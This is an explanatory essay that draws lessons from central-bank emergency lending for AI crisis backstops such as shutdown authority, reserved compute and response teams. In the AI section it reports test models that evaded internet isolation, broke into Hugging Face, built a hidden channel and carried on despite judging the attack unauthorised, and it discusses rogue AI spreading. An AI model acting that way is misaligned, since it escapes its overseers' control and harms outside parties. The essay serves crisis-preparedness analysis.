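# Emergency backstops for AI crises: what the lender of last resort can teach

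## What a lender of last resort does

A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends in a financial panic to sound borrowers who cannot borrow elsewhere. The Bank of England gradually took on this role during the nineteenth century, and central banks still justify their emergency loans by rules that two English writers drew up at that time. Such a lender is one kind of backstop, an emergency capacity set up in advance for when ordinary arrangements fail. Legislators and researchers now propose backstops for artificial intelligence, including a legal power to order a dangerous system shut down. Lenders of last resort have a record of more than 150 years, including some serious failures, and a simple example with small numbers can show how they work.

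### How a run breaks a sound bank

A bank borrows from depositors, who can ask for their money back at any time, and lends most of it to people who will repay months or years later. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 10 in cash, plus loans that will bring in 100 when they fall due. Its assets exceed its debts by 10, so it can eventually repay everyone. But if the bank had to sell those loans today, buyers would pay only 60, since they have no time to check the borrowers and may be short of cash themselves.

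Now depositors withdraw 50. The bank pays out its 10 in cash and raises the other 40 by selling two thirds of its loans. The remaining third will bring in about 33, but the bank still owes 50 to the remaining depositors. In this example, the tipping point is a withdrawal of 25. To meet it, the bank uses its 10 in cash and sells loans worth 25 for 15, which leaves 75 in loans against 75 in deposits. Any further withdrawal leaves the bank unable to repay the other depositors in full.

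Depositors can work this out, at least roughly. Someone who would happily leave money in the bank if everyone else did has good reason to join the queue once one forms, even if the rumour behind it was false. If all the depositors come at once, the bank can raise only 70, and the people at the back of the queue lose money. This is called a bank run, and it can make a bank fail simply because depositors fear that it will.

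Suppose instead that a central bank lends 40 at 5% interest. The bank can then pay the 50 without selling anything. When its loans fall due, it collects 100, repays 42 and has 58 left to meet the remaining 50. It would survive even if every depositor left, because it could borrow 90 and repay 94.5 out of the 100. The central bank helps only by waiting for the loans to fall due, which nobody else can do in a panic.

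A bank in this position is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay today even though its assets exceed its debts. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth, and a loan does not change that. If the loans in the example would bring in only 80, the same emergency loan would leave 38 for the last 50 of deposits. The depositors who ran would be repaid in full, and those who stayed would bear the whole loss. A lender acting quickly cannot always tell whether a bank is illiquid or insolvent, so it asks for collateral, assets that the borrower pledges and the lender keeps if the borrower fails to repay. It may also charge a penalty rate, an interest rate above the normal market rate, so that banks borrow from it only in an emergency.

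The damage goes beyond one bank's customers. *Guarantor of Last Resort* (Judge 2019) describes how forced sales at steeply reduced prices shrink credit and business activity. Customers of other banks also begin to wonder whether their own bank is safe.

### The rule of Thornton and Bagehot

The banker Henry Thornton wrote *An Enquiry into the Nature and Effects of the Paper Credit* (1802) in response to the crisis of 1797, when the Bank of England suspended cash payments under the cost of the wars against France. *The Classical Concept of the Lender of Last Resort*, a 1975 Richmond Fed article by Thomas Humphrey, collects the key passages. Thornton observed that when one bank fails, its neighbours tend to suffer runs, and that a large and early supply of money can stop them. He did not want the Bank to rescue whoever had failed first. Relief should be neither "so prompt and liberal" that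 reckless bankers escape the consequences nor "so scanty and slow" that everybody else suffers, and he admitted that the Bank would often find this balance hard to keep. He also expected every large firm in trouble to plead that the public interest depended on its survival.

Seventy years later, Walter Bagehot turned this into instructions in *Lombard Street* (1873). He edited *The Economist* and had watched the Bank of England through several panics. His first rule was to lend only at a very high interest rate, and to raise the rate early. The high rate acts as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" that keeps away people who would borrow just in case and saves the reserve for those who need it. His second rule was to lend at that rate on all good securities, as much as the public asks for.

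Bagehot meant security that is good in ordinary times. In a panic, sound assets sell at terrible prices, and a lender who valued them at those prices would add to the panic. The central bank in the example above therefore has to value the loans at close to 100, even though their market price is 60. Bagehot thought the worst thing it could do was refuse a borrower with good security, because the news would spread through the market within half an hour and frighten everyone else who held the same kind of asset. He thought refusing unsound borrowers did little harm because they are a small minority. The rule depends heavily on this empirical claim, because if half the market were unsound, lending only to the sound half would still leave people with much to fear.

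Bagehot also wanted the Bank to announce its policy before any panic began. In *Lombard Street*, he distinguished an alarm, the opinion that certain people will not be able to pay, from a panic, the opinion that most people will not. Settling an alarm takes far less money than settling a panic, because the lender has to keep only a few debtors paying on time. Early and certain help therefore costs less than late help. Some of it may require no cash, because a merchant was often content to see the loan credited in the Bank's books and never drew on it. Bagehot thought the Bank's actual policy was to lend heavily while leaving people unsure whether more would follow, which he called "the worst of all policies".

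In summary, the advice is to lend freely to sound borrowers, on good collateral and at a high rate, and to say so in advance. This wording is a later summary, and Judge reports that economic historians cannot find the usual formula in Bagehot's text. The Richmond Fed's *Lender of Last Resort* (1989) adds Thornton's main priority, which is to protect the money supply as a whole and let insolvent institutions fail. The promise to lend and the high rate also work together. According to a more recent Richmond Fed account, the promise reassures markets, while the unpleasant terms give them a reason to avoid needing the loans.

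### The panic of May 1866

The episode that Bagehot had most in mind began with the failure of Overend, Gurney, London's largest dealer in bills of exchange. These bills are merchants' written promises to pay a fixed sum at a later date. Overend, Gurney bought them at a discount, using money that commercial banks had deposited with it and could call back, so like a bank it was exposed to runs. From about 1860 it also put money into shipping lines, ironworks and railways, and lost it. Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert (2016), in *The demise of Overend Gurney*, put its average losses at £500,000 a year, and report that it was insolvent by £4 million to £5 million on a balance sheet of around £20 million.

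On 9 May 1866 a court ruled that Overend & Gurney could not collect a debt from a railway company, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. According to Schneider (2021), in *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*, the partners asked the Bank of England for £400,000. Three bankers examined the firm's books and found the business rotten, and the Bank refused. The refusal fits the rule Bagehot later wrote down. It also suited the Bank, which was then a private company with shareholders. Overend was its largest rival in discounting bills, and in 1860 had organised the withdrawal of £1.4 million in notes to force the Bank to change its lending policy. Schneider thinks the rivalry may well have influenced the decision.

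Overend closed its doors at half past three on 10 May 1866. By the next day crowds had blocked Lombard Street "like the Strand on a procession day", according to a report from that week reprinted in The Spectator (1966). The Bank raised its lending rate from 8% to 9% and lent more than £4 million in one day to bankers, brokers and merchants, against government stock and bills. Its reserve was £5,727,000 that morning, and the Governor expected to end the day with about £3 million.

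This bold lending did not stop the panic. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 tied the quantity of notes the Bank could issue to the gold it held, and everyone in the City could see the reserve shrinking towards the point where the Bank would have to stop lending. On the afternoon of 11 May, newspapers wrongly reported that the government had suspended the Act. Schneider recounts that the panic eased on the false report, and that once people learned the truth, anxious bankers crowded into Downing Street to ask for an actual suspension.

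That night the Prime Minister, Lord Russell, and the Chancellor, William Gladstone, wrote to the Bank that it should issue notes beyond the legal limit immediately if it needed to. Loans made this way had to carry at least 10% interest, and the profits, after a fair charge for the Bank's trouble, would go to the public. In the letter, which Sowerbutts and colleagues transcribe, the government promised only to ask Parliament for approval afterwards. The bankers had asked for a bill of indemnity, and accounts of the episode sometimes mistakenly say they got one. The general panic ended almost at once when Gladstone announced the decision in the House of Commons. The Bank raised its rate to 10% on 12 May and held it there for 95 days, far longer than in earlier crises.

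The Bank never broke the limit. Over five days it lent £12,225,000, by Schneider's figures, and its notes and coin fell from £5.8 million on the eve of the panic to £1.2 million a week later. It stayed inside the law partly by borrowing spare banknotes from London banks each evening and returning them in the morning. The London and Westminster Bank sent £140,000 on 15 May and further sums every day until 6 June. The Bank's motive was commercial, because profits on notes issued beyond the limit would have gone to the Treasury, while profits made within it belonged to the shareholders. Its profit for the half-year was 38% higher than a year before.

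The permission calmed the market although the Bank never used it, because people's expectations changed on the night of 11 May. The false rumour that afternoon also suggests that expectations mattered, since it brought relief without adding any notes to the supply. But the loans, the higher rate and the letter all arrived within two days, so nobody can say how the market would have behaved if one of them had been missing. Even so, by July around 200 joint-stock companies had gone into the courts.

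In September the Governor told shareholders that the Bank had not flinched from its duty to support the banking community. Bagehot took the word "duty" as a commitment to do the same in the next crisis. Directors such as Thomson Hankey objected that this doctrine would make bankers careless. The Bank itself made no commitment, so it did not yet follow the last part of the rule, which was to say in advance that it would lend. Schneider finds that its Governors stayed vague on purpose, to limit carelessness among bankers and to protect their own freedom of action.

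### A border through Mississippi

Researchers cannot tell from a single panic how much the lending achieved. Comparing many panics is also difficult, because central banks lend most where the trouble is worst, so heavy lending often coincides with heavy failure. An older dispute concerns the Great Depression of the 1930s, when thousands of American banks closed. Some economic historians argue that many of these banks were illiquid, and that loans from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have saved them. Others argue that falling prices and defaulting borrowers had made the banks insolvent, so loans would have achieved little.

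The Federal Reserve consists of twelve regional banks, and in 1913 its organisers drew a district border across the middle of Mississippi. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta got the southern half of the state and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis got the northern half. Richardson and Troost (2009), in *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, used this border as a natural experiment. Atlanta followed Bagehot's rule, and had rushed cash to troubled areas in four earlier panics. Officials in St. Louis believed that credit ought to shrink in a recession, and they required a bank to put up two dollars of its most liquid assets as collateral for each dollar of cash it borrowed. Both policies were older than the Depression, and neither had much to do with conditions in Mississippi, where the counties on both sides of the border grew cotton under the same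 state banking law.

In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, a financial conglomerate in Tennessee, collapsed. No Mississippi bank had links to it, but weeks of bad news wore down depositors' confidence, and runs began on 19 December. Forty-nine banks soon closed. In the three weeks after Caldwell's failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta had already increased its lending to member banks across its district by $2.8 million, while lending in the St. Louis district fell by $2.1 million. Few of Mississippi's small-town banks belonged to the Federal Reserve, so most of them got help indirectly, through larger city banks that borrowed from it and lent to them.

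Richardson and Troost followed every bank in the state. They counted suspensions, in which a bank closed to depositors for at least a day, and liquidations, in which it never reopened.

| Year (July to June) | Lending policies | Suspended, Atlanta half | Suspended, St. Louis half | Liquidated, Atlanta half | Liquidated, St. Louis half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | Different, but no panic | 7.1% | 3.0% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
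| 1930–31 | Different, with a panic | 14.2% | 39.5% | 7.1% | 18.6% |
| 1931–32 | Similar | 14.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% |

Before the panic (first row), banks in the Atlanta half were doing slightly worse. After July 1931 (last row), when St. Louis dropped its opposition and began to lend more easily, the two halves looked much alike. The gap is large only in the middle row, when there was a panic and the policies differed. It also holds among banks close to the border, and in statistical models that allow for each bank's finances and the characteristics of its county. Another shock could explain the gap only if it struck the northern half for about ten weeks and stopped exactly at the border. Richardson and Troost searched newspapers, examiners' reports and Federal Reserve records for such a shock and found none.

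Their evidence also bears on the dispute about illiquidity. Examiners had graded the assets of the banks that closed, and their grades show that many sound banks closed where the lender stood aside. During the panic months, 37 of the 67 banks that closed in the St. Louis half had good assets, compared with 3 of 12 in the Atlanta half, where the lender lent. The forced sales described in the textbook example also occurred. Receivers selling the leftover assets of failed banks recovered 99% of the estimated value in the Atlanta half and 80% in the St. Louis half, where far more assets came onto the market. Trade also suffered more in the St. Louis half, where the number of wholesale firms fell by 35% between 1929 and 1933, compared with 18% in the Atlanta half. Atlanta's borrowers repaid their loans, and Atlanta made a profit.

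This is strong evidence for one farming state in one panic. It is weaker evidence for 1931 and after, when bad loans drove more of the failures and the two halves of the state fared alike. It is also better evidence for lending than for promising to lend. Richardson and Troost suspect that the public did not know beforehand that the two districts had different policies, so the benefit probably came from the cash that arrived and owed little to expectations. The panic of 1866 shows the power of a promise more clearly. *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) tested lending more widely. It compared counties along the border of the whole Atlanta district and found that measures to supply cash to the banking system cut bank suspensions by 32 to 48%.

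When the runs reached Mississippi, the Atlanta Fed already had the authority to lend, the money to lend, and an organisation that had been through several panics. Proposals for an acute AI crisis include rough counterparts to each. Shutdown authority is a government's legal power to issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI model. Reserved compute is a supply of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, or of time on them, set aside beforehand for defenders to use in an emergency. Response teams are groups of specialists who prepare in advance to work out what a misbehaving or misused AI system is doing and help contain it.

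## Deciding which AI crises a backstop could help with

The designers of an AI backstop first have to decide which crises it is for. A lender of last resort treats one narrow kind of crisis, in which cash is scarce, fear worsens the shortage, a believable promise of cash calms people before any of it arrives, and the remedy adds something to the market. An AI crisis may share all of these features or none. Five kinds of acute AI crisis differ on these points, and recent events offer at least a partial example of most of them.

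### Five kinds of crisis

An AI system can escape its operator's control while still running on machines whose location the operator knows. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A fairly mild case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. The models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert exposed the activity on 19 July. The company began stopping the test runs that day and later quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

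OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time, but it did not know that it needed to. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know that the models had built a hidden channel for sharing discoveries. The company also acted without any government order in a separate case. It paused an unreleased model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

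Stolen weights are harder to deal with, because thieves who copy them can run the model without its developer. An emergency order to the developer would shut down only the developer's own copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) discusses a closely related problem, a rogue AI system that spreads. Shutting it down is fairly simple while it runs only in data centres, but tracking down many copies on consumer hardware may be effectively impossible. Much the same must be true of stolen copies.

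In a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks, defenders can run short of things they cannot buy quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July break-in from the victim's side. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but the safety filters of the commercial models they tried could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests. The company instead ran an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Many victims would not have the skill and the machines to do this.

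Fear of attacks can also do damage by itself. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the problems seemed to come from updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and that the US government saw no sign of an attack. AI tools had been finding security flaws quickly, and institutions were racing to fix them before hackers could exploit them. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a congressional official's view that institutions were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also attributes some of the failures to hurried patches. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven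 outages the new normal?*, reports that the outages set off panic buying. The evidence about causes is early and partly second-hand, but if it is right, fear of an attack led institutions to cause some of the disruption themselves.

An older attack suggests that early help can limit this sort of damage. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House. Some trusts might have kept working if they had known that advice was coming within the hour.

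Services can also fail because a model they depend on disappears. In early September 2026 the AI assistants Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, made by three different companies, all went down on the same morning. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that the longest outage, Grok's, lasted three hours and 37 minutes, and that no common cause had been established. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence of a kind of run, in which users of the first service crowd onto the second and bring it down. But a surge of users can overwhelm a provider. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage that Claude's developer, Anthropic, blamed on such a surge, although most business connections kept working. The outages so far have been short, but Wilkinson and colleagues worry about a simultaneous failure of the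 major providers that spreads to banking, healthcare and food distribution.

No leading AI developer has clearly failed financially yet. One that ran short of cash might quickly lose its chip suppliers, customers and best staff, each leaving partly because the others might, much like a bank run. But an emergency lender would have more trouble with the collateral. A bank can pledge loans with a repayment date, while an AI company would have to pledge chips, which age quickly, or model weights, whose value can collapse when a rival releases something better.

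| Crisis | What is scarce | Does fear make it worse? | Would a credible promise of help reduce harm in advance? | What does the remedy do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System outside its operator's control on known hardware | Early knowledge of what the system is doing | Hardly | Hardly | Stops the system |
| Stolen weights | Time, and ways to trace copies | A little, if defenders rush | Only among likely victims | Stops the copies that investigators find; supplies defences against the rest |
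| Wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks | Responders, tested patches, models that accept defensive work | Yes, through hurried patches and needless closures | Partly | Supplies help |
| Sudden loss of a widely used model | Substitute models and chips to run them | Probably, through hoarding and crowding | Yes, up to the size of the reserve | Supplies a replacement |
| Financial failure of an AI company | Cash, and someone to keep the service running | Yes, as creditors, customers and staff leave | Yes if the company is sound, little if it is insolvent | Supplies money, and may replace the owners |

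### Testing the differences from finance

Nobody can create chips or experts in a day the way a central bank can create the money it lends. Suppose three AI companies can each serve 100 customers and each has 80. If one fails, its 80 customers need a place elsewhere, but the other two companies have room for only 40, so 40 customers go without. If the customers of the two working companies also fear a shortage and book a tenth more capacity than they need, they take up 16 of the 40 free places, and 56 customers go without.

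A public reserve with room for 40 customers would solve the problem if everybody trusted it, because nobody would have a reason to hoard, but it would leave 16 customers without a place if people doubted it. A promise backed by chips can therefore achieve some of what Bagehot expected from a promise of cash. If a second company fails, however, 160 customers are looking for 20 places, and the reserve still leaves 100 of them with nothing. Customers can work this out in advance, so they would not believe a promise to cover everybody and would start hoarding early.

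The Bank of England faced similar doubts in May 1866, until the government's letter lifted the limit on how many notes it could issue. Governments can't increase the supply of chips by issuing a letter. They can move chips from less urgent work to more urgent work, but that leaves fewer for other users.

This objection is much weaker when the shortage is of knowledge or permission, because both are easy to copy. One security researcher halted WannaCry's spread by buying a domain name, which protected computers everywhere. Hugging Face lacked permission to use the commercial models for forensic work, and the models' providers could have granted it in minutes if they had vetted the company beforehand. A tested patch takes almost no effort to copy, but each recipient still has to install it, and the November outages suggest that old computer systems can take only so many changes at a time.

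The second difference is that a financial panic depends on what people believe, while a dangerous AI system stays dangerous whatever they believe. But belief is rarely the only problem in finance either. On Judge's reading of the historical record, depositors in a crisis usually have good reason to doubt their bank. A financial crisis therefore usually combines a real fault with the extra harm that frightened people do, and an AI crisis can too. A promise of help can reduce needless hospital closures, rushed patches and hoarded capacity, but it does not remove the flaw, the thief or the runaway system.

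A promise might reduce the hazard itself in one way, through deterrence. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that credible containment plans would deter a hostile AI system by making it less sure that it could take control. This assumes that the system plans strategically and knows about the preparations. The July models are weak evidence against relying on deterrence. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and possibly risky, and then carried on. However, nobody had threatened them with a shutdown, so the case does not test deterrence directly. For now, it would be unwise to count on it.

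The third difference is that emergency lending adds cash to a market that lacks it, while a shutdown takes a service away from people who may need it. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers, Fortune (2026) described many large European companies as collateral damage, although Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its other models stayed available. Broader shutdowns do more harm. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affect at most a single data centre, and the next restrict whole computing clusters or networks. The most drastic shut down power and production, which could interrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

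Gruetzemacher concludes from this that officials will order a necessary shutdown more readily if they know society can bear it, so food stocks, drug supplies and spare power capacity make the order easier to give. Similarly, on a smaller scale, an official will find it easier to suspend a model that hospitals use if they can be offered a substitute. Shutdown authority and reserved compute should therefore go together, because a shutdown can create a shortage that the reserved compute would relieve.

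### Guarantees, resolution, trading halts and fire brigades

Central-bank lending is only one model a designer could copy, and Judge thinks it is too weak even for finance. Lending by Bagehot's rule stops a run only if depositors know that their bank is sound. If they doubt it, a loan can make matters worse, because the lender takes the best assets as collateral and leaves less for the depositors. A government guarantee works either way, since depositors who trust the government to pay don't need to know anything about the bank.

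Judge therefore proposes an Emergency Guarantee Authority. It would let the US Treasury Secretary, after consulting the President, guarantee almost any financial claims if the Secretary found that the country's financial stability was under threat and no private solution was readily available. The Secretary would set the terms and could charge fees. All guarantees would expire two years after the first use of the power, and the Secretary could not protect the same class of claimants again unless Congress agreed. Within a year, the Secretary would have to tell Congress why the guarantee had been necessary and what still needed fixing. Judge wants the guarantee to stop the panic and give officials time to find the cause, with a deadline so that they cannot put it off indefinitely.

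The 2008 financial crisis partly tested this idea. Within a week of the investment bank Lehman Brothers failing, investors pulled more than $170 billion out of money market funds, which many people considered as safe as bank accounts. The Treasury guaranteed the funds that chose to join its scheme, collected more than $800 million in fees and never had to pay out. The Federal Reserve launched a separate loan programme for the same funds that week, so the outcome cannot be credited to the guarantee alone. Judge also concedes that the 2008 guarantees were stopgaps, and that markets recovered fully only after banks had received new capital. Her main reply to the worry that guarantees encourage risk-taking is that investors already expect a rescue, so written limits may do more good than harm.

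A guarantee works in finance because cash is a perfect substitute for a bank deposit. But a hospital that loses the AI model it uses to read scans needs a working model within hours, and a promise of compensation wouldn't provide one. A government also can't make a dangerous system safe by guaranteeing it. Guarantees would fit the financial failure of an AI company, where they could keep chip suppliers and other creditors from leaving at once. For the other crises, the most useful part of Judge's design is its time limit. An emergency order or a draw on reserved compute could also expire on a fixed date and require officials to report on the cause.

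Bank resolution suits a company that is insolvent. An authority takes over the failing bank, keeps its essential services going, sells or closes the rest, and makes the owners bear losses. The United States has a version for financial firms other than banks, which Judge used as a rough template, but it would not cover an AI developer. An AI version would give someone the power to keep a model running and its weights secure while the developer fails. Without that power, the weights could be stolen if a bankrupt developer stopped paying its security staff. The usual weakness of resolution is delay. Judge cites research which found that earlier closures would have avoided over a third of the deposit insurer's costs from American bank failures between 2007 and 2014.

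Stock exchanges offer a different model, since they halt trading automatically when prices fall too far too fast. Gruetzemacher calls such mechanisms circuit breakers and compares these halts with the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Circuit breakers follow a preset rule, and operators can reset them quickly. He recommends them for accidents, such as AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For a system that actively tries to evade control, he recommends deliberate, increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until investigators confirm that the danger is gone.

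The distinction is sensible, but it may not be clear until late which kind of crisis is under way. In early July 2026 OpenAI treated its problem as an ordinary security fault. It closed the known gaps, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the models had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The quick reset was the wrong response, though it would have been right for the accident the company thought it had. This is a reason to use circuit breakers that pause a system automatically and require a human investigation before anyone restarts it.

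A fire brigade is a closer model for cyber defence than a bank is. Fires burn whatever people believe, and engines and crews are finite, so a town pays for them in quiet years and trains the crews beforehand. The brigade asks for no collateral and does not check whether the householder is solvent, because it also protects the neighbours. However, it can fight only a few fires at once. That is usually enough for a town, because its houses rarely all catch fire on the same day and neighbouring towns can lend engines, but computers that share a flaw can fail together, as they did in 2017. An AI response team therefore needs a way to help thousands of victims it will never visit, which in practice means publishing advice and fixes that others can apply.

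### What three earlier crises suggest

For their Chatham House case studies, Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises that differed in their global impact and in how people responded: the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that responses work best when they can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. In their account, the 2008 response succeeded because the crisis hurt all major economies alike, capable institutions were in place, experts understood the cause, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. During the pandemic, by contrast, the World Health Organization could not compel governments, which quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

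The paper recommends giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, setting trigger conditions in advance, and building technical tools such as shutdown protocols, circuit breakers and channels for distributing patches. These recommendations seem reasonable, but the cases lend them only general support. Chatham House says the chapter is "not a comprehensive crisis audit". The three crises differ in almost every respect, and without a natural experiment like the district border in Mississippi, we can't tell which difference mattered.

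The paper also judges success mainly by the reforms that followed a crisis, but a backstop has to reduce harm during the crisis itself. It counts WannaCry as a domestic success because Britain strengthened its cyber defences afterwards, although the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million and an independent researcher stopped it. The case is better evidence for the value of technical skill, inside or outside government, than for the value of official institutions.

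Chatham House holds that experts understood how the 2008 crisis spread and could diagnose it rapidly. But Judge writes that officials still lacked critical information about its causes more than a year after it began, when the Treasury went to Congress for new powers. They asked for money to buy bad mortgage assets, then used it to put capital into banks. Judge's account of those weeks is more detailed and more useful for AI, where the early symptoms of a crisis may look like an ordinary outage. A backstop should be able to start work before anyone is sure what has gone wrong.

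### Which capacity for which crisis

When an operator has lost control of an AI system that runs on known hardware, the most valuable capacity is a response team that can work out what the system is doing. The operator can usually switch off its own machines, as OpenAI did. Shutdown authority matters when the operator refuses, hesitates or fails to see the danger, and whoever uses it should keep the system off until the team has found the cause. Announcing this authority in advance may prevent an argument about who is in charge, though it will not have a calming effect.

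The theft of model weights is the weakest case for a backstop. An emergency order could help briefly, while the copies are in data centres that investigators can identify. After that, governments can only help potential victims defend themselves, using the same teams and compute they would use against any wave of attacks. Spending money on preventing the theft would probably achieve more than spending it on a backstop.

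The best combination against a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks is a response team organized like a fire brigade and reserved compute with a capable model already approved for defensive work. Promising this help in advance has some value, because hospitals and banks that know whom to call and how soon advice will come have less reason to unplug their systems or install every patch at once. Shutting down a widely used model could backfire if defenders depend on it and attackers have their own model.

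The sudden loss of a widely used model is the AI crisis most like those a lender of last resort handles. Reserved compute would help if it came with a model ready to run and contracts that let customers switch to it. Because the reserve is limited, its managers should promise it to hospitals, payment systems and other essential users, and plainly tell everyone else that they must arrange their own fallback.

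The financial failure of an AI company would not at first require any of the three capacities. Temporary public loans or guarantees could help a solvent company survive a panic, if a government decided that taxpayers should support one at all. An insolvent company needs a resolution procedure that keeps essential services running and protects the model weights while the owners take their losses. Reserved compute would become useful only if that procedure failed and the model went offline.

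## How central banks obtained their emergency powers

Somebody needs the legal authority to use each of these capacities. A legislature can grant a broad standing power, such as permission to lend to anyone in an emergency, and trust officials to use it well. It can write narrow rules about who may receive help and on what terms. Or it can make no provision, so that officials have to act first and seek legal cover afterwards, as the British government did with its letter of May 1866. Officials can use a broad power in a crisis that nobody foresaw, but they can also use it to favour their friends. Narrow rules are easier to enforce but less likely to cover the next crisis. Acting first can be quick if officials are willing to risk a court later ruling that they broke the law.

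The United States has tried all three, mostly through section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend to borrowers other than ordinary banks. Congress wrote it broadly in 1932, officials stretched its meaning in 2008, and Congress narrowed it in 2010.

### A power written in a week

*The Political Origins of Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* (Sastry, 2018) traces the Fed's emergency lending power to a telephone call on 9 July 1932 between Charles Hamlin, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, and Senator Carter Glass. Congress was about to let another government lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, make loans to any person. Hamlin told Glass that if anybody was to have that power, it should be the Fed. Two days later Glass attached Hamlin's proposal to a small road-building bill, and Congress passed it within the week. Hamlin had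 not consulted the rest of the Board, whose members strongly disapproved of the procedure. The Senate had limited the power to two years, so it would have lapsed in 1934 unless Congress renewed it, but Glass removed the limit in the final negotiations.

The clause applied in "unusual and exigent circumstances", a phrase Congress did not define. At least five Board members had to vote to use it. A regional Reserve Bank could then lend to any individual, partnership or corporation that could not get adequate credit from other banks. The loan had to be secured "to the satisfaction of" the Reserve Bank, and the borrower could pledge only the short-term business debts that the Fed already accepted from its member banks.

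By 1936 the Fed had made only 123 of these loans, worth $1.5 million in total. The largest was $300,000 to a typewriter manufacturer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender of More Than Last Resort* (2002) attributes the small number to the high interest rate, the restrictions on the loans, and later laws that gave businesses better places to borrow.

The Board also read its new power narrowly. In July 1932 it ruled that the word "corporations" did not include banks, which shut out the thousands of banks that had not joined the Federal Reserve System. In mid-March 1933, after every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, President Roosevelt's secretary asked the Board to reconsider. The Board refused, although it had decided four days earlier that the same words in a newer clause did include those banks. Its members thought that non-member banks should go to the Reconstruction Finance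 Corporation, and that lending to them would be unfair to the member banks, which had paid for the system. Congress had to pass another law, which Roosevelt signed on 24 March, to let the excluded banks borrow for a year. In 1966 the Board reversed its reading and authorised emergency loans to non-member institutions, although Congress had never changed the word "corporation".

Congress made a more useful change in 1991. After the stock market crash of 1987, Senator Chris Dodd wanted the Fed to be able to lend to securities firms, which had few of the business debts that the clause required as collateral. Congress deleted that requirement, so a borrower could pledge anything that satisfied the Reserve Bank. Sastry quotes a 1994 article in the Fed's journal that described the amendment as technical, for use in "extremely unlikely circumstances". In 2008, lending under section 13(3) passed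 $700 billion, and much of it would have been illegal under the 1932 rule on collateral.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The Fed first used the power on this new scale in March 2008, when it lent about $29 billion to take over risky assets from Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, so that JPMorgan would buy the rest. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson provided some legal cover in a letter that supported the loan and acknowledged that any loss would reduce the profits the Fed pays to the Treasury. The Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a standing programme of loans to large securities dealers.

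In the second week of September 2008, lenders and customers pulled their money out of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The Fed did not rescue it, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on 15 September. On 16 September the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act governed both decisions, and people have argued ever since about whether it allowed the Fed to treat the two companies so differently.

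Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, has repeatedly maintained that he wanted to save Lehman but that the law forbade it, because Lehman's collateral fell well short of the loan it needed. In April 2010 testimony excerpted by beSpacific, he told Congress that Lehman needed "both substantial capital and an open-ended guarantee" to open on the Monday morning, and that no agency had the authority to provide either.

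In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), the economist Laurence Ball argues that Lehman had enough collateral for a loan and that legal doubts did not drive the Fed's decision not to lend. In his simplest calculation, he assumes Lehman's assets and debts were each worth about $570 billion. Of the debts, $115 billion was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once and Lehman could sell nothing, it would have had to borrow $455 billion against $570 billion in assets. Ball thinks Lehman really needed much less, about $88 billion for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing programme for securities dealers accepted.

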